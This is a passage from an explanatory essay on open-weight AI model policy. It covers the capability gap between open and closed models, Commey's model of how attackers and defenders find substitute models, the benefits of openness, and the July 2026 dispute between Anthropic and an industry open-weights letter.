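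The estimate covers only cyber skills. The real gap may be slightly smaller, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. The estimate doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was still well below the newest closed models at hacking. For AI in general, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

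These months are useful only if the right people can use them. Commey points out that a state agency may steal a closed model or find a substitute while a small hospital's security team simply goes without. If λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes and t is the time in years, the share of the group that still has none, and so stands to gain from a release, is

e^(−λt)

With Commey's illustrative rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year. Withholding the model would therefore delay a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But almost all opportunistic attackers would still lack a substitute, so they would gain most from publication. They are also the only attackers whom removable refusals might stop, so how quickly copies without those refusals spread is important to the decision.

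One compromise is to give defenders the model first. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which selected security partners tested before the company widened access and finally published the weights. In Commey's model, this head start succeeds only if defenders put protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need six months on average, a six-month head start has about a 52% chance of success under Commey's assumptions, and a one-year head start has about 64%. Doubling the head start adds only 12 percentage points because some attackers find a substitute in the meantime.

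Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. How often each policy is best depends heavily on the input ranges chosen, so the comparison is more useful for showing what a developer needs to measure than for making the decision.

### What openness is good for

Delay also has a cost in lost benefits. Much of what researchers know about refusal comes from open models, because experiments such as those of Arditi and Orgad and their colleagues require reading and changing a model's internals. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them. (They also note that some research needs the training data, which most developers don't publish.)

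Open weights let a hospital or bank run a model without sending confidential records to another company. The model also stays available, whereas a provider can change or discontinue a hosted one. Competition lowers prices too. AISI estimated that one long test run cost about $85 on the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open.

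Defenders benefit when they can adapt a model and run it on their own systems, especially if they work with confidential code or can't access the best closed models.

A developer who measures a model's added risk against existing open models should measure its added benefit against them too. If a similar open model already exists, another one adds little risk but may also add little benefit. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh risks against benefits.

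### The dispute of July 2026

These arguments became a public dispute after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the US Treasury secretary said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open models. A White House official also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation.

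On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and can't easily trace modified versions. But they oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and repair weaknesses in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

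Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), but Anthropic did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. He asked instead for limits on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

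Amodei disagrees with the letter about defence. He thinks broad access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders, particularly in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He wants to settle such questions by testing models before release.

Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models would gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk that rules will entrench the largest companies. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, rent out computers or build products on free models, so they would gain from fewer restrictions. These interests don't show that either side's arguments are wrong, but they are a reason to want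 independent tests.

### Facts about tampering, other facts, and values

Better evidence on tamper resistance could settle part of this disagreement. If a safeguard held for a year against skilled attackers who share their results, there would be little reason left to give it no credit. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop safer open models and share its methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. That plan depends heavily on guardrails that users can't easily remove, or on ways to remove dangerous capabilities permanently. If neither works, American open models would still be an alternative to Chinese ones, but not a much safer one.

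The argument between Amodei and the signatories over attackers and defenders is also factual, but tampering tests can't resolve it. People who agree that refusals offer no protection once weights are public can still disagree about whether defenders repair software faster than attackers exploit it, or how soon attackers would find a substitute. Answering those questions requires evidence from real attacks and repairs.

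Other disagreements would remain even if all the facts were known. People differ over how much everyday benefit justifies a small chance of catastrophe, whether a few companies should control the most capable models, and who is responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. On the last question, Williams and colleagues compare a developer that follows its competitors to one of several asbestos mines that employed the same worker. Exposure at any two of the mines would have been enough to cause the worker's disease, so each mine could claim that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all of them liable.
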